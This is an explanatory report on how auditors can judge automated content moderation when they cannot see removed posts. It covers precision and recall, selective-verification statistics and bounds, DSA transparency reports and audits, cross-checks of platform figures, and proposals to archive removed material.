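# Auditing automated content moderation when auditors cannot see what was removed

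## What automated moderation removes, and what an auditor is left with

Content moderation means finding material that breaks the law or a service's own rules and then deleting it, hiding it or showing it to fewer people. Software now does most of this on the large social media platforms. In the theoretical paper *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Meta employees Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) write that automated systems decide essentially every eligible item unless the law requires a human to do so. Related software checks uploads against lists of illegal images, keeps blocked web pages from loading, cleans the text and pictures that train AI models, and screens edits to online encyclopedias.

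Platforms remove too much content for anyone to check it all by hand. Facebook alone took down more than 790 million items in the first three months of 2025, or close to nine million a day, according to Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025). That count excludes bulk spam and phishing.

Auditors normally estimate how often such a filter errs by drawing a random sample of its decisions, having competent people judge each case again, and counting the disagreements. This works for posts that the filter left up. It usually fails for the removed set, meaning all the items that the filter took down or kept out in a stated period, because the auditor cannot get the items. The auditor then has only a count of the removed items, sometimes with a label such as "hate speech".

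### One post, from upload to deletion

Suppose a human rights group uploads a video of a killing that an armed group first published as propaganda. Software first computes the file's hash, or fingerprint, a short string of characters derived from the file, and looks it up in a hash list of known forbidden files. Identical copies have identical hashes. Looser methods also catch near copies, such as a video with an added border or a slightly altered soundtrack. Neither method takes into account who is posting or why. *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, describes this case, in which a platform may allow footage as a record of war crimes but forbid the same footage as terrorist propaganda, and a matching system can confuse the two.

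Moderation software also struggles with small differences that people spot easily. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a misleading image about public health, a screenshot of that image, and a third version in which two changed words make the headline true. Meta warns that a filter matching too loosely will remove millions of posts that break no rule.

If the video matches nothing on the list, it goes to a classifier, a model trained on earlier human decisions. The classifier gives the post a score, roughly the probability that it breaks a given rule. A separate program uses the score to choose an action. In Meta's system the options include deleting the post, demoting it and sending it to human reviewers. The cut-off score for removal is called the threshold. Raising it means that the filter removes less and that a larger share of what it removes breaks the rules,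 but more violations stay up. Lowering it does the reverse. Where to set the threshold is a policy choice, and companies change it. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's announcement of January 2025 that Meta would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content".

The video may well be removed before any employee watches it. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, most removals happen automatically, often before any user has seen the post. Meta also reports that in most categories its software finds more than 90% of the content the company acts on before anyone reports it. Reviewers get a selected remainder, ranked so that they see the potentially most harmful items first. Their role is shrinking further. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move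 to "AI-first enforcement" wherever a new system has outperformed the existing one in all of the company's own tests. People still write the policies, evaluate the models and make the highest-stakes decisions, such as the final ruling on an appeal against the loss of an account.

The platform then tells the user, in the feed or in a support inbox, that the post broke a rule, and may count the violation as a strike against the account, as Meta's *Taking down violating content* explains. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) governs this notice. The DSA is a 2022 law on online platforms and the source of most current duties to audit them and to give outsiders access to their data. It requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, file that statement in a public EU database and report regularly on their moderation. Services with more than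 45 million monthly users in the EU have heavier duties.

Meta notified users about "over 90%" of the 790 million items removed from Facebook in one quarter, which leaves up to about 79 million removals without a notice. A user who knows about a removal can appeal, and has six months to do so under the DSA. The platform deletes its copy at some point after the appeal window closes or the appeal fails.

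The table below shows who can see the post itself at each point, rather than only a count or label. Practice varies between companies, and access to illegal images is far more restricted.

| | While the post is up | Removed, still on file | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who posted it | Yes | Own copy, plus the notice | Own copy, if any |
| Human reviewer | Only if the software or a report sends it | Only if an appeal reaches a person | No |
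| Platform analyst | Yes | Yes | Logs, labels, fingerprints |
| Paid auditor | As the public does | Whatever the platform opens | Logs and counts |
| Regulator | As the public does | Whatever it has the power to demand | Logs and counts |
| Researcher | Yes, with delays and gaps | No | No |
| Public | Yes | No | No |

A post that the filter stops before publication never enters the first column at all.

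### Why removed items go unseen

Platforms delete removed content, and to some extent they have to. British data protection law sets no fixed retention period, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's privacy regulator, tells moderation services in *How long should we keep personal information for* that they may not keep personal information indefinitely just in case it proves useful. The ICO says an outside firm that only runs a classifier may need the content no longer than the analysis takes, while a firm that handles appeals can justify keeping it longer. The platforms' own retention periods are hard to determine. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in terms of service, reads Meta's terms as deciding retention case by case, with no stated maximum for most kinds of data.

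Platforms also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that are no longer available. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, compared what two test accounts saw on Instagram and TikTok with what the platforms' official research interfaces later returned. Posts that a platform removes drop out of those interfaces. Meta sends researchers lists of items that have become invalid and requires them to erase their copies and certify that they have done so. TikTok requires them to refresh their data at least every 30 days and discard whatever is no longer available. When Bekavac and Mayer looked up their TikTok posts again within weeks, between 17.7% and 23.3% were gone. Of the missing posts, 7 to 10% had passed a million plays. At the last check, 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. These figures come from one account's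 feed, and the missing posts include some that users deleted or that belonged to accounts that went private. The interface does not give the reason a post is missing, so even researchers who had recorded the posts before they disappeared could not tell how many TikTok's moderation had removed.

Posts that never appeared are even harder for an auditor to examine. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), an analysis of Facebook around the 2021 riot at the US Capitol, used data collected for another purpose and could therefore cover only posts that Facebook deleted after publication. The data included no images or videos. Quick removals were also more likely to be missing, so an outsider who studies removals this way sees mostly the slower ones.

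Privacy law is a separate obstacle, even when the platform still has the removed post. The post can contain a name, a face, a medical history or a quarrel between friends, and its author may be glad it is gone. A company needs a legal ground to share such posts with outsiders. The main form of research access that Bekavac and Mayer examined, under Article 40(12) of the DSA, covers "publicly accessible" data, and a post is no longer publicly accessible once it is removed.

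In many countries, it is a crime to possess or knowingly view images of child sexual abuse, with narrow exceptions for police and a few designated bodies. This restriction affects a fraction of what a general social network removes, but every image that a hotline uses to compile a hash list of such material.

The obstacles need different remedies. Legislators can require platforms to keep removed posts for longer, and a secure reading room with vetted visitors can address much of the privacy concern. Neither remedy helps if the auditor would commit an offence by opening the file.

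Keller and Leerssen observed in *Facts and Where to Find Them* that independent researchers struggled to measure how accurately platforms apply their own rules, partly because there was so little reliable information about the specific text, images and videos that platforms removed. They contrasted this with copyright, where a public data set of takedown requests exists. Because researchers could examine individual requests to Google's web search there, rather than only a count, they found that 28% contained questionable legal claims and 4.2%, or about 4.5 million requests over six months, were plain mistakes with no connection between the page and the claim.

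### Precision, recall and a million posts

Filters make two kinds of mistake. A wrongful removal is a removed item that did not break the rule applied to it. A miss is an item that broke the rule and stayed up. Two ratios put these mistakes in proportion:

- Precision is the share of removed items that did break the rule: correct removals ÷ all removals.
- Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the filter removed: correct removals ÷ (correct removals + misses).

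Low precision means the filter removes posts that break no rules. Low recall means users still see material the rules prohibit. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) tie precision to freedom of expression and recall to the right to non-discrimination. They argue that a regulator needs both numbers because a single summary figure hides which right is being limited to protect the other.

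Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts in a month, of which 20,000 break its rules. Its filter removes 18,000 posts, of which 16,200 broke a rule and 1,800 did not. The 982,000 posts left up therefore include 20,000 − 16,200 = 3,800 that break a rule. The filter's precision is 16,200 ÷ 18,000, or 90%, and its recall is 16,200 ÷ 20,000, or 81%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 99.4%, but a filter that removed nothing would score 98% because nearly all posts are harmless. Wei and colleagues show the same effect on real comments. They built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it over 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 6% of them toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, even though it found only a third of the toxic comments and had a precision of 58%.

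This has legal consequences because Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools but does not define accuracy. A 2024 implementing regulation adds precision and recall and requires platforms to describe their method. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, it does not specify what evidence the figures must rest on.

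An auditor who sees only the 982,000 posts left from the million, plus the published total of 18,000 removals, can estimate the 3,800 misses quite well by sampling. But she knows nothing about the removed posts except their number. If all of them broke the rules, precision is 100% and recall is 18,000 ÷ 21,800, or about 83%. If none of them did, both are zero. Her evidence is equally consistent with everything in between. Accuracy must lie between 97.8% and 99.6%, so it is the only one of the three measures she can state with confidence, but it is also the least informative.

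The auditor cannot conclude that the filter is working just because few violations remain on the platform. The following two filters show why.

| | Careful filter | Reckless filter |
|---|---|---|
| Posts uploaded | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Posts removed | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Correct removals | 16,200 | 1,800 |
| Wrongful removals | 1,800 | 16,200 |
| Misses | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| Rule-breaking share of survivors | 0.39% | 0.39% |
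| Precision | 90% | 10% |
| Recall | 81% | 32% |

The reckless filter runs on a platform with fewer violations, where only 5,600 uploads broke the rules. If the auditor knew how many violations had been uploaded, she could subtract the ones the filter missed to find how many it correctly removed. But to learn that total, she would have to count the violations in everything users uploaded, including the 18,000 posts she cannot see.

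Filters of very different quality can also leave the same share of rule-breaking posts on a single platform. Suppose another filter runs over the original million posts and removes 100,000, of which 83,483 are removed wrongly, while missing 3,483 that break the rules. Again, 0.39% of the remaining posts break the rules. Recall is slightly higher than the careful filter's, at just under 83%, but precision is far lower, at 17%. The larger number of removals might make the auditor suspicious, though a wave of abuse could explain it just as well. Real totals are equally hard to interpret. Facebook removals that qualified for a notice fell from more than 1.1 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to 790 million a year later, which could mean a more careful filter, a laxer one, less abuse or different rules.

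A platform keeps the posts it removes, at least for a while, and can estimate precision by having people label a random sample of them, a task that Wei and colleagues call statistically simple. Recall is harder and more expensive for the platform to estimate, because misses are rare and reviewers have to read a great many harmless posts to find them. An outside auditor can pay for that reading, but she cannot buy access to the removed posts she would need to estimate precision.

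### Selective verification

Statisticians encountered this problem, called selective verification, long before online platforms existed. Selective verification means checking only some decisions, chosen by a process linked to the outcome, so that the checked decisions do not represent the rest.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses the textbook example, a blood test for prostate cancer that measures a protein called PSA. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which settles whether a man has cancer, only if his PSA exceeds some level, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so nobody knows how many men below that level also have cancer. A hospital that computed the test's quality from its biopsy records would find few missed cancers, because few men below that level would have had a biopsy.

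Colin Begg and Robert Greenes gave the problem its classic treatment in 1983 and proposed a correction. It takes the rate of disease among verified patients with a given test result and applies it to unverified patients with the same result. The method needs some verified patients on each side of the threshold, and the doctors' choice of whom to verify must not depend on anything relevant that is missing from the records. Even when both conditions are met, the correction can be unreliable. The simulation study just cited found such corrections inadequate when there were few false negatives (sick patients whom the test had classed as healthy).

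Machine learning researchers encountered the same problem in court decisions. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) asked how to tell whether an algorithm would make better bail decisions than judges do. Researchers can observe whether a defendant fails to return to court only if the judge releases him, and the released defendants are not a random sample. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks, treats the medical and judicial versions of the problem as closely related. It cites evidence that a model's measured performance can be badly wrong when researchers evaluate it only on patients whose outcomes are known.

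An outside auditor of a moderation filter can verify only the content that the filter did not flag, much like someone who must judge a bail system by the conduct of the people it released. PSA screening has the opposite limitation. It verifies the people whom the test flags, so precision is observable but recall is in doubt.

The auditor is in one way worse off than researchers who study judges' decisions to jail defendants. Judges differ in strictness, so a defendant jailed by one might have gone free under another, and researchers can use such comparisons. A filter with a fixed threshold removes everything above it, so no posts with equally high scores survive for the auditor to examine in place of the missing ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) names two assumptions under which it can recover a single answer from selectively observed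 outcomes. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, whether a case is observed is unrelated to its outcome. The second, which economists call overlap, is that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. The removed posts fail the second assumption, so a correction has no comparable posts to draw on.

The platform's own checks are also selective unless they use random samples. Reviewers see the posts that the software ranks highest, and removals get a second review when their authors appeal. If 900 of the 18,000 authors in the example appealed and 540 won, an auditor could use the file to calculate an error rate of 60% among appealed removals or 3% among all removals, but the true rate is 10%.

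### Bounds in place of an estimate

An auditor who cannot see what was removed can still report a range that must contain the answer, as long as the missing quantity has a known minimum and maximum. In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989), the economist Charles Manski showed how to obtain this range by substituting those extremes for the missing data. The method doesn't require a theory of why the data are missing.

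For the million posts the argument takes one line. The share of rule-breaking posts among all uploads equals

(share among survivors × 0.982) + (share among removed posts × 0.018).

The auditor knows everything here except the share among removed posts, which lies between 0 and 1. The total must therefore lie between 0.38% and 2.18%. The range is 1.8 percentage points wide, which equals the fraction of posts she cannot see. This is a reasonably good answer to a question about all uploads.

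Precision is the share of removed posts that actually broke the rules. The auditor can see none of the removed posts, so precision could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Recall depends on precision. If precision is *p*, recall is 18,000*p* ÷ (18,000*p* + 3,800), which rises from 0 to about 83% as *p* goes from 0 to 1.

Worst-case bounds are often too wide to act on. An auditor can narrow them by adding assumptions. If she assumes that at least half of the removals were correct, recall must lie between 70% and 83%, which is a usable range. But the narrower range comes from the assumption, which is very nearly what she set out to test. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) makes the general point that data alone never suffice for inference, which always requires assumptions about the population and the sampling. Starting from the worst case lets a reader see how much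 each added assumption contributes to the final answer. A platform that publishes "90% precision" without giving access to the evidence asks the public to accept its assumptions along with the result.

The other way is to get better data. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) calculated bounds on how many people had caught the virus when tests went mainly to those with reason to suspect they had it, and concluded that random testing would help enormously. Similarly, a modest random sample of the 18,000 removed posts would help the auditor more than reading all 982,000 that survived. Even a biased source, such as appeals, can help if she uses it only to set a limit. As Agarwal and colleagues argue, each genuine reversal, a removal that the platform itself undoes after an appeal, slightly lowers the upper bound on precision, regardless of who chose to appeal.

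### Five views and three questions

Auditors often cannot inspect removed posts, and people who work on the problem disagree about what should replace inspection. Some think the platforms' own sampling is enough if paid auditors check it. Many researchers hold that platforms must keep removed material and give them access to it. Others expect little cooperation from platforms and want outsiders to test the filter independently, for instance by submitting their own posts and recording which ones disappear. Still others consider appeals and independent review the best check, because the person who wrote the post can supply it. For material that is illegal to view, one proposal would replace inspection with cryptographic proofs about a list or filter that reveal nothing about its contents.

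Much of the disagreement is over three questions of fact. The first is whether seeing the rejected material leads to a different verdict on a filter than records and counts would. The second is whether a protected sample, a random part of the removed set kept under restricted access, can replace full access. The third is whether human overseers keep to the task and standard they started with. This third question applies even to cryptographic proofs about a list of forbidden images, because they depend on someone having correctly judged what belonged on the list.

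## The view that platforms' own sampling, checked by paid auditors, is enough

A platform can look at everything its filter removed until it deletes the files. It also has the context a reviewer needs to judge a post fairly, including the surrounding conversation, the account's history and the wording of the rule on that day. Its staff can draw a few thousand removals at random, have trained reviewers judge them afresh and publish the resulting precision. The platform can do this without showing outsiders a stranger's medical history or requiring a legislature to decide how long platforms should keep deleted posts.

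Supporters of this view answer the objection that a company may judge its own work too generously by pointing to financial accounts. A company's own staff prepare them, and investors still rely on them because an outside firm has examined the records and signed an opinion. The auditor tests a sample of transactions, projects its errors onto the whole, adds any errors already known from other records, and compares the result with the amount of error she decided beforehand to tolerate. Agarwal and colleagues draw the parallel with moderation, where a removal that the platform has itself reversed is like a known error in the accounts.

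The arrangement is statistically sound, since a random sample of removals is enough to estimate precision. But platforms may not measure the right thing in practice, and auditors may not check whether they do.

### What platforms publish

Large platforms publish periodic transparency reports on their moderation. For each type of violation, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives the number of items the company acted on, the share it found before anyone reported them, and the numbers appealed and restored. It also estimates prevalence, or how often users see material that breaks the rules.

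None of these measures shows how many removals were wrong. As the earlier example showed, an accurate filter and one that wrongly removes many posts can have the same removal counts and prevalence. The share of removals found by software includes posts the software flagged by mistake. Restored posts reveal only the mistakes that someone noticed.

Precision is the figure that concerns the removed set, and Meta first published it worldwide in December 2025. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers sample the content Meta acted on and label each item as violating its policies or not. Sometimes two people label the same item and a third settles disagreements. Meta then estimates the share of all such actions that were correct, with a 95% confidence range. The measure covers "the majority of enforcement actions", and Meta says it is still extending it to the rest.

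Before that, the company had published only rough estimates. In January 2025, when it announced that it would loosen enforcement, Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes, excluding actions against large spam attacks. In May, it claimed in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that Meta did not explain how it had calculated the reduction.

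Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, with precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put average precision at the end of the first half of 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. By Meta's own count, about one Facebook removal in eleven is still a mistake. Precision has probably improved since January 2025, but outsiders cannot tell by how much because the January estimate spanned ten percentage points.

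Meta also put its mistakes at less than 0.1% of everything users post. But it counts hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, and 0.1% of even one hundred billion is 100 million.

Internal measurement catches problems that outsiders would miss. Meta disclosed in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for "a very brief period" in late 2025. An outsider could hardly have spotted this from the quarterly totals alone.

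### What EU law adds

The DSA makes much of this reporting mandatory. The largest platforms must publish transparency reports twice a year. Article 42 also requires them to break down the accuracy, precision and recall figures due under Article 15 by each of the 24 official EU languages. The 2024 implementing regulation set a common template, and the first reports to use it cover the second half of 2025.

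Article 24 requires platforms to send each statement of reasons to the public database "without undue delay". The eight largest social media platforms filed 630 million statements for the second half of 2025. Each statement records the legal or contractual ground for the decision, the category of violation, the type of content, the relevant dates, whether software found the item, and whether software made the decision.

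The database does not contain the post itself or any means of finding it. For the video of a killing described earlier, a reader could learn that a platform had removed a video as terrorist content and that software had made the decision, but not whether the uploader was praising the killers or documenting a war crime. Leaving out the content protects users' privacy, but readers cannot tell from the database whether any single decision was right.

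Article 37 of the law requires each of the largest services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. The auditors' opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. If it is negative or positive with comments, the platform must publish a report on what it will do about the auditors' recommendations.

### What the auditors conclude

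Meta commissioned an audit before the DSA required one. In 2022 it published a review by the accounting firm EY, which found that the company had fairly stated its enforcement metrics. Those metrics did not yet include precision, so the review did not cover how many removals were wrong.

Evidence on the mandatory audits comes largely from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), a comparison of the audits of 21 platforms and two search engines. KPMG sells such audits itself and so has an interest in the system's reputation. It counted opinions on individual legal obligations:

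| Opinion on an obligation | First year (2023/24) | Second year (2024/25) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The reported results improved, with two qualifications. Four platforms underwent their first audit in the second year, so the two columns cover different groups of companies. The shares in each column also add up to 100%, so they exclude the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. Facebook, Instagram and the retailer Zalando had the most obligations without a conclusion. At Zalando, the auditors cited insufficient evidence. At Meta's two platforms, the main reason was that the European Commission was already investigating.

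The overall opinions look much worse, with 19 of the 23 services receiving a negative one and only the pornography site Stripchat receiving a fully positive one. Auditors also treated open investigations differently. X received no negative opinion on any single obligation, but its auditors gave it a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations. For Facebook and Instagram, auditors gave no overall opinion for the same reason. Comparing these opinions therefore does not show whether Instagram moderates better than X.

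Auditors can test a company's procedures (controls) or its underlying records and outcomes (substance). A platform can have well-documented procedures and still remove the wrong posts. The obligation closest to wrongful removal is Article 14(4), which requires platforms to enforce their own rules diligently, objectively and proportionately. KPMG found that all the audited services did so, but it relied mostly on processes and controls covered in other articles, so its finding is weak evidence about the precision of removals.

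Negative audit opinions on transparency reporting became less common. They fell from about 31% to 22% for Article 15(1), the basic duty to report, and from 26% to 14% for the duty to file statements in the database. The faults included duplicate or missing statements and calculation methods that nobody had documented or verified. Some reports lacked accuracy and error indicators or did not match the company's internal data, but KPMG lists these faults among the comments attached to positive opinions. So a platform could apparently omit the accuracy and error indicators, which matter most here, and still pass.

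The auditors do contradict the companies that pay them. In the audits published in late 2026, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running and rejected the site's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks. Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe this case in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* and caution that the documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. Not every platform had published its documents when they wrote on 1 December. Anyone can see whether Pornhub has site-wide age checks by visiting the site, so this is much easier to audit than the quality of millions of removals.

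### Checking the figures against one another

Outsiders who cannot see what a platform removed can still check its removal count against other counts that should match. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) did this for Instagram in *From Reports to Reality*, looking for consistency within a single report, between different kinds of disclosure, and over time. Their material included Instagram's first four DSA transparency reports, entries in the public database, risk assessment and first audit.

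In the first report, the named categories of violation accounted for only 4.9 million of the 76.3 million removals. The other 71.4 million appeared only in the total, which Instagram labelled as including "other violations". Readers therefore could not find out what 94% of the removals were for, though the gap need not be an arithmetic mistake. By the fourth report, the unexplained removals had fallen to about 148,000, or 2%.

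Comparing the disclosures turned up larger problems. Instagram's third report listed 18.0 million account terminations, while the database contained 12.6 million for the same period. In the fourth period the database had the higher count, with 23.7 million against 18.5 million in the report. Different terms may explain part of the discrepancy, since the reports count "terminations" and the database counts "restrictions". Outsiders cannot settle the matter, but an auditor with access to Instagram's logs could.

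Total removals fell from 76.3 million to 37.0 million, then to 12.1 million and 6.8 million. The reports did not explain the decline. A new spam category made up most removals in the second report and shrank by more than 80% in the third. The fall could reflect less spam, a different way of counting or a much more lenient filter, and only the last would reflect a change in enforcement.

The 2024 template was supposed to fix such problems. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, tested the first reports that used it. They compared eight platforms' filings for the second half of 2025 with all 630 million statements those platforms had sent to the database, and found problems with every platform.

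Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest reported totals within 10% of their database entries for actions they took on their own initiative under their own terms. YouTube reported 30 million such actions on user content but filed only 170,000 statements about them. Snapchat reported 19.8 million and filed 690,000. X reported 20.9 million and filed none, because it sends the database only decisions about illegal content. X marked practically all of the decisions it did send as made without automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. They rated X's transparency report among the best of the eight and its database entries the worst, and suspect that separate teams prepare the two.

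Delays add to the difficulty. The median statement reached the database 17.6 days after the decision for TikTok and 30.9 days after it for X. The two sources also differ on automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation, but neither classified any decision in the database as fully automated.

The new template did produce something valuable, a set of precision and recall figures side by side. These are the overall figures that the platforms reported about their own automated moderation, as Trujillo and colleagues collected them:

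| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

At face value, YouTube's tools for user content miss more than 99.8% of what breaks the rules, yet they have a higher accuracy than its tools for ads, which miss almost nothing. The 96% precision for Facebook in the EU filing is also higher than the 91% Meta gives for its enforcement worldwide. The two Meta figures need not conflict, since the EU filing covers only automated moderation and a different period, but an outsider cannot tell how much of the gap comes from those differences.

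The three ratios limit one another, so they can be checked against each other. Snapchat's precision of 94% implies about 6.4 wrongful removals for every 100 correct ones, and its recall of 95% implies about 5.3 misses. If Snapchat had counted no other decisions, its accuracy would be 100 ÷ 111.7, or about 90%. Adding harmless posts that the filter rightly left alone could only raise it. An accuracy of 84% is therefore impossible if all three figures describe the same decisions. Snapchat may have averaged results from separate groups or used different samples for different measures.

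The same calculation for TikTok gives a minimum accuracy of 91.7%, almost exactly what it reported. Its accuracy figure must therefore leave out nearly all the harmless posts that the filter correctly ignored. Facebook's figure must include a large number of them. With 96% precision and 52% recall, Facebook's filter makes about 96 mistakes for every 100 correct removals, so its accuracy can round to 100% only if the figure counts more than 19,000 decisions for every 100 correct removals. Facebook's 100% and TikTok's 92% measure different things, so ranking the two platforms by accuracy would be meaningless.

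The breakdown by language is no more reliable. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of posts. Speakers of Maltese or Estonian, for example, often cannot find out how well a filter works in their language.

Trujillo and colleagues propose clearer definitions and an automatic check of every filing before publication. That would catch wrong codes and impossible combinations, but consistent figures can still be wrong. Facebook's two counts of its moderation actions differ by only 7%, but neither would change even if half of its removals were mistakes.

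### Accuracy without a definition or a target

A platform can satisfy the duty to report accuracy in several ways. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish figures based on a fresh review of sampled decisions from figures based on complaints, where accuracy is the share of decisions that nobody has overturned on appeal. The law's wording permits both. Complaint-based figures take almost no extra work, because the platform already has the records.

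In the earlier example, where the platform reversed 540 of its 18,000 removals, this method gives an accuracy of 97%, but the true precision is 90%. If the platform judged appeals more strictly and granted only 180, its measured accuracy would rise to 99% even though the filter's decisions were no better. Measured accuracy would reach 100% if users couldn't find the appeal form and so filed no appeals.

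Published reports already mix such measures. Sekwenz and colleagues found that Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, while TikTok reported an accuracy of 98.6% and an error rate of 1.4%. A reader cannot conclude from these labels that Instagram's software made six times as many mistakes as TikTok's. Platforms must now describe their method, so a careful reader can at least find out which kind of measure a report uses.

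Another gap is that the DSA requires platforms to disclose how accurate their tools were, but not to set an accuracy target beforehand. If a platform never committed to 95% precision, it has not missed a target by reporting 91%. Financial auditors, by contrast, decide in advance how much misstatement they will tolerate.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that platforms declare precision and recall targets for a defined set of decisions, such as one policy area in one language over six months. A platform's own reversals could then sometimes prove that it had missed its target. A company would have reason to set low targets, so they would require it to declare the same target it uses internally and publish a reason for any change. It would also have to fix and publish the definition of the set along with the target, because it could otherwise redefine the set to exclude difficult decisions. They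 have not tried the proposal on any platform's records.

Even with a declared target and a properly random sample, the people who label the sample can repeat the filter's mistakes, because they work from the same rulebook and often with the same training and tools. If the rulebook leads everyone to mistake reporting on terrorism for support of it, the filter will remove the reporting and the reviewers will confirm the removal. Measured precision will then be high despite the wrongful removals, and the confidence interval won't reflect the error because it covers only chance variation in sampling.

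A platform's measurements depend heavily on how its reviewers label the samples. Meta attributed apparent increases in several kinds of violating content in late 2025 largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which altered the labelling. Precision is estimated from labelled samples too, so retraining could also change it. Meta has announced that AI tools will help measure prevalence while it deploys more advanced AI to enforce the rules. If both kinds of system miss the same violating posts, the prevalence estimates will leave those posts out.

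An auditor could guard against this by drawing her own random sample from the removed set and having people outside the company label it. Article 37 already entitles her to the data if she asks before the platform deletes it. Agarwal and colleagues add that someone other than the platform should set the sample size and define the sampled population in advance, because a smaller sample gives a wider range and makes a bad result harder to establish. Such an audit would answer most of the objections to this view. It would cost more than a review of procedures, and the platform would still pay for it.

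## The view that removed material must be kept and opened to researchers

An auditor who draws her own sample of removals still works for the platform, and once the platform deletes the files, nobody can check her work. Many researchers, archivists and human rights groups therefore want platforms to keep what they remove and to let independent people study it.

Supporters of this view argue that a rule can only be judged against the items it was applied to. Nobody can calculate an error rate for "no praise of terrorism" without deciding which particular posts break the rule, and reasonable people will disagree about some of them. When a platform's reviewers label a sample and the company publishes a score of 91%, they have settled those disagreements for the public. Researchers who have the posts can apply a strict reading and a loose one to the same material and report how much the result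 changes. They can also ask questions nobody at the company thought of at the time, such as whether a filter wrongly flags one dialect's slang as threats. None of this is possible once the posts are deleted, whereas an archive that proves useless or dangerous can still be destroyed later.

### Removed posts as evidence of crimes

Removed posts can also be evidence of atrocities. Perpetrators, victims and witnesses post footage of these crimes, and prosecutors at the International Criminal Court and in European countries increasingly rely on it. For its 2020 report *"Video Unavailable"*, Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 items on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that it had cited since 2007 to support allegations of abuse, and found that 619 of them (11%) were gone. It sent the companies the links and asked to regain access so it could archive the material, but they did not grant the request.

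Some of the footage may well have broken the platforms' rules, so the 11% is not an error rate. Human Rights Watch accepts that companies should quickly take down material that could incite violence, but it objects to the permanent loss. The figure also leaves out anything that software removed before the organisation's staff could find and cite it.

Police in most countries can use a warrant or court order to make a platform hand over what it still has. International investigators have much less power, and journalists and campaign groups, who have often been the first to document atrocities, have none. One European war crimes investigator told Human Rights Watch about finding deleted posts every day, some of them possibly crucial evidence. The organisation called for an independent body to preserve such material, sort it and decide who may use it, but none existed in 2020.

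Prosecutors and auditors would need different kinds of archive. A prosecutor needs a particular file with the faces, names and upload details intact, and may need it soon, while an auditor needs a representative sample of everything the filter removed and can often do without the names.

### The locked cabinet

*Platform Accountability Through Digital "Poison Cabinets"* (2021), by John Bowers, Elaine Sedenberg and Jonathan Zittrain, proposes a detailed design for an archive of removed posts. The design, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, borrows from the *Giftschrank*, or poison cabinet, a type of locked collection in German libraries. In the 16th century a duke of Bavaria locked up hundreds of heretical books instead of destroying them, so that his court and its church allies could study their opponents' arguments. Libraries later kept erotic and politically subversive works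 in the same way.

Each time a platform removed or demoted a post, its systems would save a record of the action and the reason, possibly with a full copy of the post. The records would go into a dark archive, which only its custodian can open. Archivists would then redact names and other identifying details. After months or years, accredited researchers could apply to use the material.

Bowers and colleagues accept that keeping everything in a usable form may be too ambitious at first. They suggest recording little more than tags for every action and keeping fuller archives for selected events, such as an election or the introduction of a new rule. A committee of company staff and outside researchers would choose the events and decide whether a representative sample could stand in for a complete collection.

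The platform could run the archive itself. An archive run by an outside custodian, such as a consortium of leading libraries, would be more accountable, and smaller companies could share the cost. Researchers might have to work on site, or send queries to a system that returns only statistics, so that no posts leave the archive. The custodian could audit these queries, but researchers would remain free to publish their findings.

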